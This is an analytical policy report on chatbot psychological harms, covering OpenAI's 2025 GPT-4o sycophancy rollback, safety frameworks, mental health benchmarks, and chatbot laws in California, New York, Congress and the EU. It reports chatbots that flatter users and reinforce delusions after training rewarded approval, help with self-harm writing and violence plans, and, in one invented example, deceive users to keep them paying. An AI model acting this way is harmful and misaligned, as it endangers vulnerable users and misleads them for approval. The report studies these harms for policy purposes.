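The problem came from training. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

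In an invented example of how this could happen, a man tells the chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him. A reply that questions this scores 8 on the main signal and 3 on user approval, while a reply that agrees scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, the questioning reply scores higher. If user approval makes up 30% of the total, the questioning reply gets 6.5 and the agreeing one gets 6.9, so the model learns to agree.

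Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

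User approval is a poor guide to this kind of harm. Most people can enjoy some flattery without being harmed, and someone whose delusion the chatbot confirms may like the flattery most. A small A/B test, like the trials described earlier, includes too few vulnerable people to reveal a rare harm.

OpenAI recognised the problem only after the release, from two days of user feedback and other early signals. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure could have affected many of them.

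The company then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block launches over problems with personality, honesty or reliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. But it did not say what sycophancy score would stop a release, so outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps this promise.

This is OpenAI's own account, but much of it is credible because it reflects badly on the company. It suggests that OpenAI could have found the problem before release if it had tested for it. The change was so large that conversations with misguided or angry simulated users would probably have exposed it.

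### Manipulation and persuasion in company frameworks

Less than two weeks before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks covered by its main safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including cybersecurity and biology and chemistry. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and by limiting political campaigning and investigating misuse.

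Requiring risks to be measurable can become circular, because a company that doesn't develop tests for a harm can then leave it out for lack of a good test. OpenAI has a separate list of research categories for severe risks that don't yet meet its criteria. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was missing from that list too. Even if OpenAI had kept persuasion as a category, a test of whether a model can change people's minds might not have caught a model that agreed with whatever they already thought.

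OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec but acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was also preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

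Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. The current version, in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

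This threshold would probably not have applied to the GPT-4o update. Google classes manipulation as a misuse risk, in which a threat actor uses the model to cause harm, whereas nobody intended GPT-4o to reinforce delusions. Google also has a lower threshold for weapons, covering harm that is "significant but not severe", and no equivalent for manipulation. After a model's first release, Google repeats the full assessment only if a new version has gained meaningful capabilities or performance, which may not be true of an update that makes a chatbot more flattering. OpenAI's framework may have a similar weakness. According to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, the revised framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025).

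Google DeepMind tests on people whether its models can manipulate them. A company representative told Axios that its new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a study in which researchers recorded people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups with it. In one of the AI groups, the researchers explicitly steered the model. They then measured attitudes and behaviour again, and debriefed the participants. They assessed how well the manipulation works (efficacy) separately from how readily the model tries it (propensity).

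Separating propensity from efficacy would be useful in a frontier law. A high propensity to manipulate might call for retraining, while high efficacy could justify limiting who can use the model, even if it rarely manipulates anyone without instructions. But such studies have the same main limit as the persuasion trials described earlier, since researchers can't ethically try to push volunteers into violence or psychosis.

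### Tests for mental health

OpenAI's later tests deal more directly with vulnerable users. In October 2025 the company updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, and introduces new tests for mental health and emotional reliance.

A year later, OpenAI said its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Digital Trends reported these figures in *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing The Wall Street Journal. At a 1% failure rate, a conversation with 100 responses would have a 63% chance of containing at least one failure if failures were independent. But failures probably cluster in the hardest conversations,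 and some will be minor, so a rate of serious failures per conversation would be more informative.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) points out that most earlier mental health tests of AI models concentrated on emergencies. The new benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5% are not acute, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Two clinicians independently wrote scoring criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. Models have improved but still struggle to ask for the right context and judge urgency. Diario TI cautions against treating the scores as independent clinical validation because OpenAI designed the benchmark, graded the answers with one of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and published the results.

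Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, provides a more independent check. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of models from several companies. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the relevant conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They almost never endorsed suicide, but still helped with creative writing when the details suggested it might be about the user's own death.

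These percentages are useful for comparing models, since each model faced the same simulated users. They don't estimate how often chatbots harm real people, because Transluce made many of those users deliberately difficult. The wide range among new models suggests that some developers could do much better. GPT-4o's high figure suggests that the April 2025 rollback didn't return users to a safe model. However, Transluce tested GPT-4o through the interface for software developers, and the version in ChatGPT may have behaved differently.

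The conversations were also short, averaging about 20 messages. The 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues collected had each exchanged about 20,000 messages with chatbots across all their conversations. A model that resists a delusion for 20 messages may not resist it for months, particularly if it has access to earlier conversations.

Good results on one set of tests don't guarantee good results on another. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

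### What a workable threshold would need

A threshold should apply to a specific behaviour, because an average score for mental health can hide dangerous failures. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench, an open benchmark for health questions. Postpartum depression accounted for 26.8% of them and psychosis for 0.9%, or about three conversations. A model could mishandle all three and still get a high average score. The article recommends separate results for each topic and type of failure, comparison with human experts, and repeated tests as models change.

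A law might require that a model reinforce delusions in no more than 5% of conversations with a defined range of simulated users. That figure is invented, but clinicians could help set a realistic one by talking to the same simulated users. The test would need a large sample. If a model reinforced delusions in 40 of 1,000 conversations, its true rate could plausibly be between 2.8% and 5.2%, so it might still exceed the limit. With 160 failures in 4,000 conversations, the range would narrow to 3.4–4.6%. Both ranges assume that the conversations are independent, but repeated conversations with the same simulated user are not.

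The testers would also need to keep some simulated users secret. Transluce has published its transcripts and user profiles, which lets others check its work, but a developer could train a model to do well on those profiles. The testers could also include healthy users with unusual opinions, because otherwise a model could pass by treating every odd belief as an illness and sending everyone to a crisis line.

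Testing for dependence would need a staged release, with the kind of randomised comparison suggested earlier. Before giving an update to everyone, a company could spend a month measuring its effect on loneliness, time spent with other people and difficulty in stopping. OpenAI already had the means to do this in 2025, but its A/B test measured whether people liked the update. A month might still be too short, and it is a long delay for a company that updates its models often. A law could require this test only for major changes to memory or personality.

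### Thresholds for catastrophe are uncertain too

Defenders of narrow laws can fairly object that thresholds for societal harms would involve a lot of guesswork, but the thresholds companies already use for catastrophic risk do too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable test.

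Some companies have revised their frameworks since then, but the problem remains. Google concedes in its 2026 framework that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises Google for not explaining how "significant" harm from weapons differs from "severe" harm, even though the company's two thresholds for weapons depend on that difference.

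OpenAI has had similar trouble with measurement. It first said its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. After more tests, its *Path to Astra* concluded in September 2026 that the model did. More recently, the company proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities, using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

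Capability tests still have the advantage that everyone can agree on whether a model broke into a network, while two clinicians may disagree about whether a sympathetic reply reinforced a delusion. But psychological crises are common enough that researchers could check interaction tests against what happens to users, if companies shared the data, whereas checking a biological weapons test this way would require waiting for attacks. If a model did well in simulation but its users then had more crises than another model's users, testers would know something was wrong.

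Legislators also don't need to set thresholds before requiring tests. SB 53 already lets each developer set its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. California could do the same for delusions, requiring developers to test whether their models reinforce them but letting each developer choose its own threshold. It could then set a common limit later if the results proved reliable.

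## Separate American laws for chatbots and whom they protect

California will soon require companies to test how their chatbots affect children, but not other vulnerable users. The requirement comes from a 2026 chatbot law, not from the state's frontier law, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an earlier law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53.

New York has also put the two subjects in separate laws. New York State Senate's *General Business Law* lists the RAISE Act as Article 44-B and a law on AI companions as Article 47. The companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, six weeks before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

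These chatbot laws have no compute threshold and no minimum number of casualties, so even the operator of a small app has duties towards a single user in crisis.

### SB 243 and New York's companion law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, along with some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

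It matters whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, because many of the people in the lawsuits and case reports were using it. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill with the same definition, concludes that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. Two weeks earlier, Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) had described companion chatbots more narrowly, as systems marketed specifically for emotional support and simulated relationships. The wider reading fits the statute better, because the statute defines companion chatbots by what they can do and doesn't mention marketing. Legislators also named the later bill after Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT. A court could still choose the narrower reading.

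It is less clear whether New York's law covers ChatGPT. In *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, DeFiore describes the products that prompted the law as chatbots designed or able to mimic friendship or emotional intimacy. ChatGPT can do that, but OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT for other purposes.

SB 243 regulates operators, the companies that make companion chatbots available to people in California. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. It must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish the details. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three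 hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content.

New York requires AI companions to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). Companies must also remind users that they are talking to AI at the start of each session and every three hours, according to the Rockland County Business Journal. The reminders are for adults as well as children.

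New York's and California's suicide protocols differ slightly. New York's concerns what users express, so a chatbot that referred a suicidal user to a hotline and then discussed methods with him might still comply. California's must aim to prevent that discussion. Both states require companies to have a protocol, but neither guarantees that it will work. In the Raine case, OpenAI contends that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times. The family alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a session or alerted his parents, according to Nhando (2026), in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*. If both accounts are true, the referrals alone did little to help him.

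From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. The Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data, but the number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Ten thousand referrals could come from 10,000 users, or from 1,000 users who each received ten. A company that improved its detection would also report more referrals, even if its users were no more suicidal than before.

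The final law leaves out three requirements that were in a July 2025 version of the bill. Operators would have had to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and whether the user or the chatbot raised them, and to undergo regular outside audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. They would also have had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can encourage compulsive use.

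Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The plaintiff must still show that the violation caused the injury, so the difficulties of proving causation in ordinary lawsuits remain. The RAISE Act, by contrast, gives individuals no right to sue, and New York leaves enforcement of its AI companion law to the attorney general.

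### California's stricter rules for children

Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, in the same week that he signed SB 243. Her original text would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children and required developers to classify their systems by potential harm, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The narrowed version that reached Newsom would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain behaviour, including encouraging self-harm or violence.

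Newsom objected that children could not prepare for a world full of AI if the state prevented them from using it. His veto message, in California Legislature's *AB 1064*, called for an approach that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". His concern about the bill's wording was reasonable, because almost any chatbot can say something harmful if a user tries hard enough. He promised to work on another bill the following year.

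Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children. They dropped it after child safety and civil society groups argued that the legislature should write the rules. Two parallel bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, built on the measure. Legislators set AB 2023 aside on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). They passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, as California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* reports. Newsom signed it on 10 September as Adam's Law. OpenAI, which Adam's parents are suing over his death, publicly supported the bill that day, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

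The main change from AB 1064 is that a company can comply by taking reasonable measures against harmful behaviour, even if its chatbot remains capable of it. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists 14 kinds of behaviour, including excessive flattery, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, and encouraging a child to harm other people.

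By default, operators must also turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and stop push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings, although the memory rule is looser for users aged 16 or over. The limits fit the proposed mechanism for delusions well. A chatbot with no memory can't build on what a child told it the night before, and a one-hour session gives a delusion less time to grow.

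Operators must either determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections for children. A company that chose the second option would have to apply the two-hour limit to any adult whose age it didn't know. Most large companies will probably check ages instead, so adults are unlikely to benefit much.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children, describe how it tested for them and reduce any it finds. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* calls these assessments annual, but the final text ties them to releases. This is the closest American equivalent, for psychological harm, to the assessments that frontier laws require for catastrophic risk. There are two weaknesses:

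- An update counts as a substantial modification only if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. A company might argue that an update that makes a chatbot more flattering does neither.
- The psychological harm has to be severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child". That could exclude harm that affects only unusually vulnerable children, who may be the most likely to develop delusions.

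Legislators also weakened the bill's oversight during the summer. The June version required yearly audits, gave the attorney general every audit report and gave researchers access to anonymised audit data. The final law requires audits every two years, starting by 2029. The attorney general receives a summary but can obtain the full report only for cause. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need no audit until 2032, which may exempt many specialist companion apps.

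If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. The records could help a family in court. But the operator doesn't have to report the death to the state, so even Adam's Law won't give officials a count of these cases. By contrast, a developer whose model deceives it about catastrophic risk has to report the incident even if nobody is hurt.

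SB 1119 also appears to contain a timing mistake. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, but the duties that replace them do not start until 1 July 2027. The deletion has no such delay, so it would normally take effect on 1 January 2027. For the six months in between, operators would have no specific duty under either law to give children reminders every three hours or to guard against sexual content. The suicide protocol would still apply.

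On the same day as Adam's Law, Newsom signed SB 867, which bans toys containing companion chatbots until 2031 (CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026)). Between the start of 2025 and June 2026, legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care (Tulfo and Liu's *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (2026)). More than half of those states had enacted at least one. Washington's HB 2225, for example, like SB 243, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and prohibits sexually explicit or harmful content.

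### The GUARD and CHATBOT Acts

Two bipartisan Senate bills would set national chatbot rules to protect minors. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. Senators Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the CHATBOT Act in April 2026. The table is based on Nhando's comparison.

| | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Age verification | Compulsory; a self-reported birth date is not enough | Not required |
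| Minors' access | No companion chatbots | Parent-managed accounts under 13; parental consent from 13 to 17 |
| Chatbots covered | Any AI chatbot for age checks | Only platforms whose primary function is an AI chatbot |
| Main penalties | Criminal fines of up to $250,000 per offence for some harmful conduct | Civil enforcement, including private suits for actual damages or up to $5,000 per violation |

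The bills differ in how they would handle children who lie about their age. The CHATBOT Act's rules on consent and parental controls would apply only to users the platform has already identified as minors, so they would mostly not apply to a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20. The GUARD Act would identify more of these children, but it would also require adults to prove their age, possibly with government identification. Someone who wanted to discuss suicidal thoughts anonymously might then avoid the chatbot, or use one that ignored the law.

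The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the CHATBOT Act for a different reason. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, accepts that Congress should examine how minors use AI, but calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how teenagers may access AI. This objection is stronger for older teenagers. Few people would object to a parent managing a ten-year-old's account, but a 17-year-old with violent parents might need advice and be unable to ask their permission safely.

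The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, makes a similar complaint about the GUARD Act. Its associate policy director, Aden Hizkias, told Congress that the act's definition of a chatbot was broad enough to keep young people from AI tutors and language-learning tools.

Hawley called the GUARD Act's requirements "pretty basic things" and told Tulfo and Liu that AI companies cared most about profit. That is a reasonable answer to companies that complain about cost, but it doesn't address privacy or the needs of older teenagers. The CHATBOT Act's sponsors avoided much of the privacy problem by not requiring age verification, but this left the loophole for children who lie about their age.

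Nhando points out that neither bill would require a platform to end a conversation, notify a parent or contact the emergency services when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. The GUARD Act would make it a crime to offer a chatbot that solicits minors to harm themselves or commit violence, but this would not cover a chatbot that only failed to respond to a child in crisis. California's laws therefore already require more on suicide than either bill would.

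The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026. In June the full Senate had still not scheduled a vote on it. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed.

### Which harms the chatbot laws cover

The table shows how the California and New York chatbot laws apply to four harms. "From 2027" refers to the duties in Adam's Law that start in July 2027. California's rules probably also apply to general-purpose chatbots, for the reasons given above.

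| Harm | Minors, companion chatbots | Minors, general-purpose chatbots | Adults, companion chatbots | Adults, general-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal crisis | Covered in both states, with more duties in California from 2027 | Probably covered in California, unclear in New York | Covered in both states | Probably covered in California, unclear in New York |
| Delusion | Partly covered in California from 2027 | Probably the same | No specific duty | No specific duty |
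| Dependence | Reminders in both states, with limits on use in California from 2027 | Probably the same in California, unclear in New York | Reminders in New York only | Reminders in New York at most |
| Radicalisation | Only encouragement to harm others, in California from 2027 | Probably the same | Not covered | Not covered |

The chatbot laws do the most about suicidal crises, which frontier laws almost entirely exclude. Their protections for people in such crises cover adults as well as children, but they give adults very little protection from the other three harms.

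The main protection for adults against delusions is a notice that the chatbot is an AI. This may help someone who thinks he is talking to a human. It would do little for a man who believes that an AI has become conscious and chosen him for a mission, since he already knows it is an AI. Adam's Law requires measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious, but no equivalent rule covers adult users.

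In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states asked leading AI companies to do more about flattering and delusional outputs. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, they urged the companies to test for such outputs before releasing a model, and to recall products if they couldn't stop the dangerous ones. The request was not limited to protecting children, but the letter has no legal force of its own.

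The argument for treating adults differently is stronger for dependence. Many adults get real comfort from companion chatbots, and a law that cut them off after two hours a day would be paternalistic. But some protections would leave adults free to use a chatbot as much as they liked. For example, the early version of SB 243 restricted unpredictable rewards, and companies could also test new designs for signs of dependence. Ifländer and colleagues add that people close to a user can suffer when a chatbot replaces their relationship. None of these laws requires a company to assess that harm when the user is an adult.

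Radicalisation is the least covered of the four harms. Adam's Law requires measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to harm others. That would cover the kind of behaviour alleged in a 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI, in which chatbots suggested to a Texas teenager that killing his parents was a justified response to screen time limits. It would not clearly cover a chatbot that persuaded a child to support political violence without urging the child to commit any.

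Practical help with violence is another gap, because helping with a plan is not obviously the same as encouraging it. In May 2025 a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three girls at a school after using ChatGPT to help draft a manifesto and structure his plan, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The risk assessment under Adam's Law might cover some of this, because it concerns foreseeable physical harm to "a child" and doesn't require that child to be the user. On that reading, a company would have to consider the risk of a user stabbing a classmate, but not a teacher.

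No rule on radicalisation covers adults. The attackers or alleged attackers at Windsor Castle, Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge were 19, 20 and 18, so rules for minors would not have covered them at the time, even if California's laws had applied where they lived.

The chatbot laws also put their duties on operators, so a small company that builds a companion app on a frontier developer's model normally has to deal with any flattery the model learned in training. Adam's Law could still affect the developer indirectly, since an app company liable for flattering children has a reason to choose a model that flatters them less.

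## Laws that put both kinds of harm in one instrument

The European Union regulates catastrophic risk and many societal harms in a single law, the AI Act of 2024. In 2026 a Republican legislator in Utah tried something similar on a smaller scale, and a British parliamentary committee called for a broad AI law. Canada's new online safety bill is also broad, but mainly in the range of services it covers. Only the EU's law is in force, so most of the evidence on whether one law can deal with both kinds of harm comes from legal texts rather than results.

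### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that at least match those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of their actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build products on the models.

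This definition has no minimum number of victims, no single-incident requirement and no list of routes to harm. The 200 separate suicides among the invented cases could therefore count together as an effect on public health. The Act's examples, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes and the spread of false content. The EU also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

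The main obstacle to covering psychological harm is the requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced models. A company could argue that small chatbots can do the same harm, and the British trial of a fairly small model supports that argument. A regulator could reply that the most advanced models hold longer and more convincing conversations, and that the definition expressly mentions reach. The outcome would depend on how the psychological effects of small and large models compare, which few studies have examined.

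### What the Code of Practice makes companies assess

The Act leaves the details of risk assessment to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Independent experts led the drafting. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, these experts name OpenAI's o3 among the models that the safety chapter covers.

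That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sorts risks into two groups. Companies must always assess four "specified" risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

Companies must also list for themselves other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code gives examples they must consider, including risks to "public mental health" and risks from radicalising content. So the EU's rules expressly mention both harms that American frontier laws leave out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise distinguishes the four risks companies must always assess from the others they are expected to identify.

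After considering a risk, the company analyses it and decides whether it is systemic. The Code suggests asking whether the risk grows with a model's capabilities or its number of users, and whether it could develop quickly, set off other risks, be hard to reverse or be triggered by a small number of people. A pathogen made with a model's help meets nearly all of these criteria. Chatbot-related delusions meet some of them, because the number of cases would grow with the number of users and any resulting suicide is irreversible. But the delusions usually develop slowly, and no small group triggers them.

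If the company decides that delusions are a systemic risk, it has to treat them much as it treats biological weapons. It must describe how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk, compare it with limits set in advance and add safeguards until the risk is acceptable. The company sets these limits itself, as developers do under California's SB 53. If it decides that delusions are not a systemic risk, it does not have to do most of this work.

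The division between compulsory and other risks was contentious during the drafting of the Code. The third draft, in March 2025, left companies largely free to decide whether to consider risks to fundamental rights and society. Some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that this narrowed the law they had agreed. The final version is a compromise in which companies must consider these risks but can still conclude that a particular one is not systemic.

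The Code requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but its definition probably excludes most of the cases in the lawsuits. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. A foreign government that used a model to hold personalised conversations with a million voters before an election would fit this definition. An extremist group that used one to recruit on a large scale might too. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter its users reached hundreds of millions of people, but it probably would not fit, because nobody was using it to target them.

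The Code could be read more broadly, because it tells companies to interpret it in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk, and it lists a model's tendency to manipulate or deceive as a possible source of that risk. But companies are still working out what the category requires. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce spent part of its third meeting discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios.

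### Which incidents companies must report in Europe

The Code's reporting rules cover psychological harm much more clearly than its assessment rules do. The deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | Days to make the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
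| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to a person's mental or physical health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 |

One victim is enough to require a report, and the model's involvement can be indirect. The company must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. If a European teenager took his own life after months of conversations like Adam Raine's, OpenAI would probably have to tell the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It might also have to report a psychotic episode that put someone in hospital. The American frontier laws would not require a report in either case.

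The reports would contain some of the evidence that researchers lack. Companies must set out the chain of events and, by the final version, analyse which of the model's outputs contributed and why. They also have to look for incidents in police reports, news stories and research papers, so they can't just wait for a family to complain. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make a company less reluctant to report a death it expects to be sued over.

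The drawback is that nobody knows how many reports to expect. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users in the EU, and 10 in every 100,000 would die by suicide each year whether or not they used it, for a total of 10,000 deaths. If the company learned of chatbot involvement and suspected a causal link in 1% of these deaths, it would file 100 reports. A more cautious company with the same number of deaths among its users might suspect a link in 10% and file 1,000. The difference would come from how the companies interpreted "reasonable likelihood" rather than how dangerous their products were. The AI Office would need to set a common standard before comparing companies' report counts.

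A company might also argue that an isolated suicide is unrelated to systemic risk and so falls outside the Code's purpose. This argument is weak because the rule refers to the death of "a person".

Companies must give the AI Office their full safety frameworks and model reports, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's SB 53 is stricter about publication because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

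The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, a year after they began. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request changes, according to the Future of Life Institute's list of the Act's provisions. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code doesn't protect a company completely, because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. It is too early to tell whether the Commission will challenge a company that considers mental health and then decides that the risk isn't systemic.

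### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act also forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that manipulate people in certain harmful ways. The ban took effect in February 2025 and covers systems of any size, including a small companion app. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, it applies only when three conditions are all met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, these must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour or have that effect, and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

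For example, a companion app might tell a lonely man that it will die if he cancels his subscription, so he keeps paying until he can't afford his rent. The ban could well apply, because the app has deceived him into a harmful decision that he would not otherwise have made.

Flattery is harder to fit into the ban. The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend any manipulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But it is debatable whether a tendency to agree with users, learned in training, counts as a "purposefully" manipulative technique. The ban also requires that the distortion lead the person to a decision. Ifländer and colleagues describe a slower harm, in which a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect the chatbot's influence more than their own history. That harm may not involve any particular decision.

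A second ban, on exploiting vulnerable people, may suit some of these cases better. It applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require deception or a distinct decision. Someone with a long-standing psychotic disorder might count as disabled. The ban probably would not cover a healthy but lonely adult, although his loneliness may make him vulnerable.

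Both bans cover harm to others as well as to the user, so they could apply if a chatbot manipulated someone into an attack. They would not cover a change of belief that led to no harmful behaviour, so they avoid some of the free speech problem with a rule against radicalisation.

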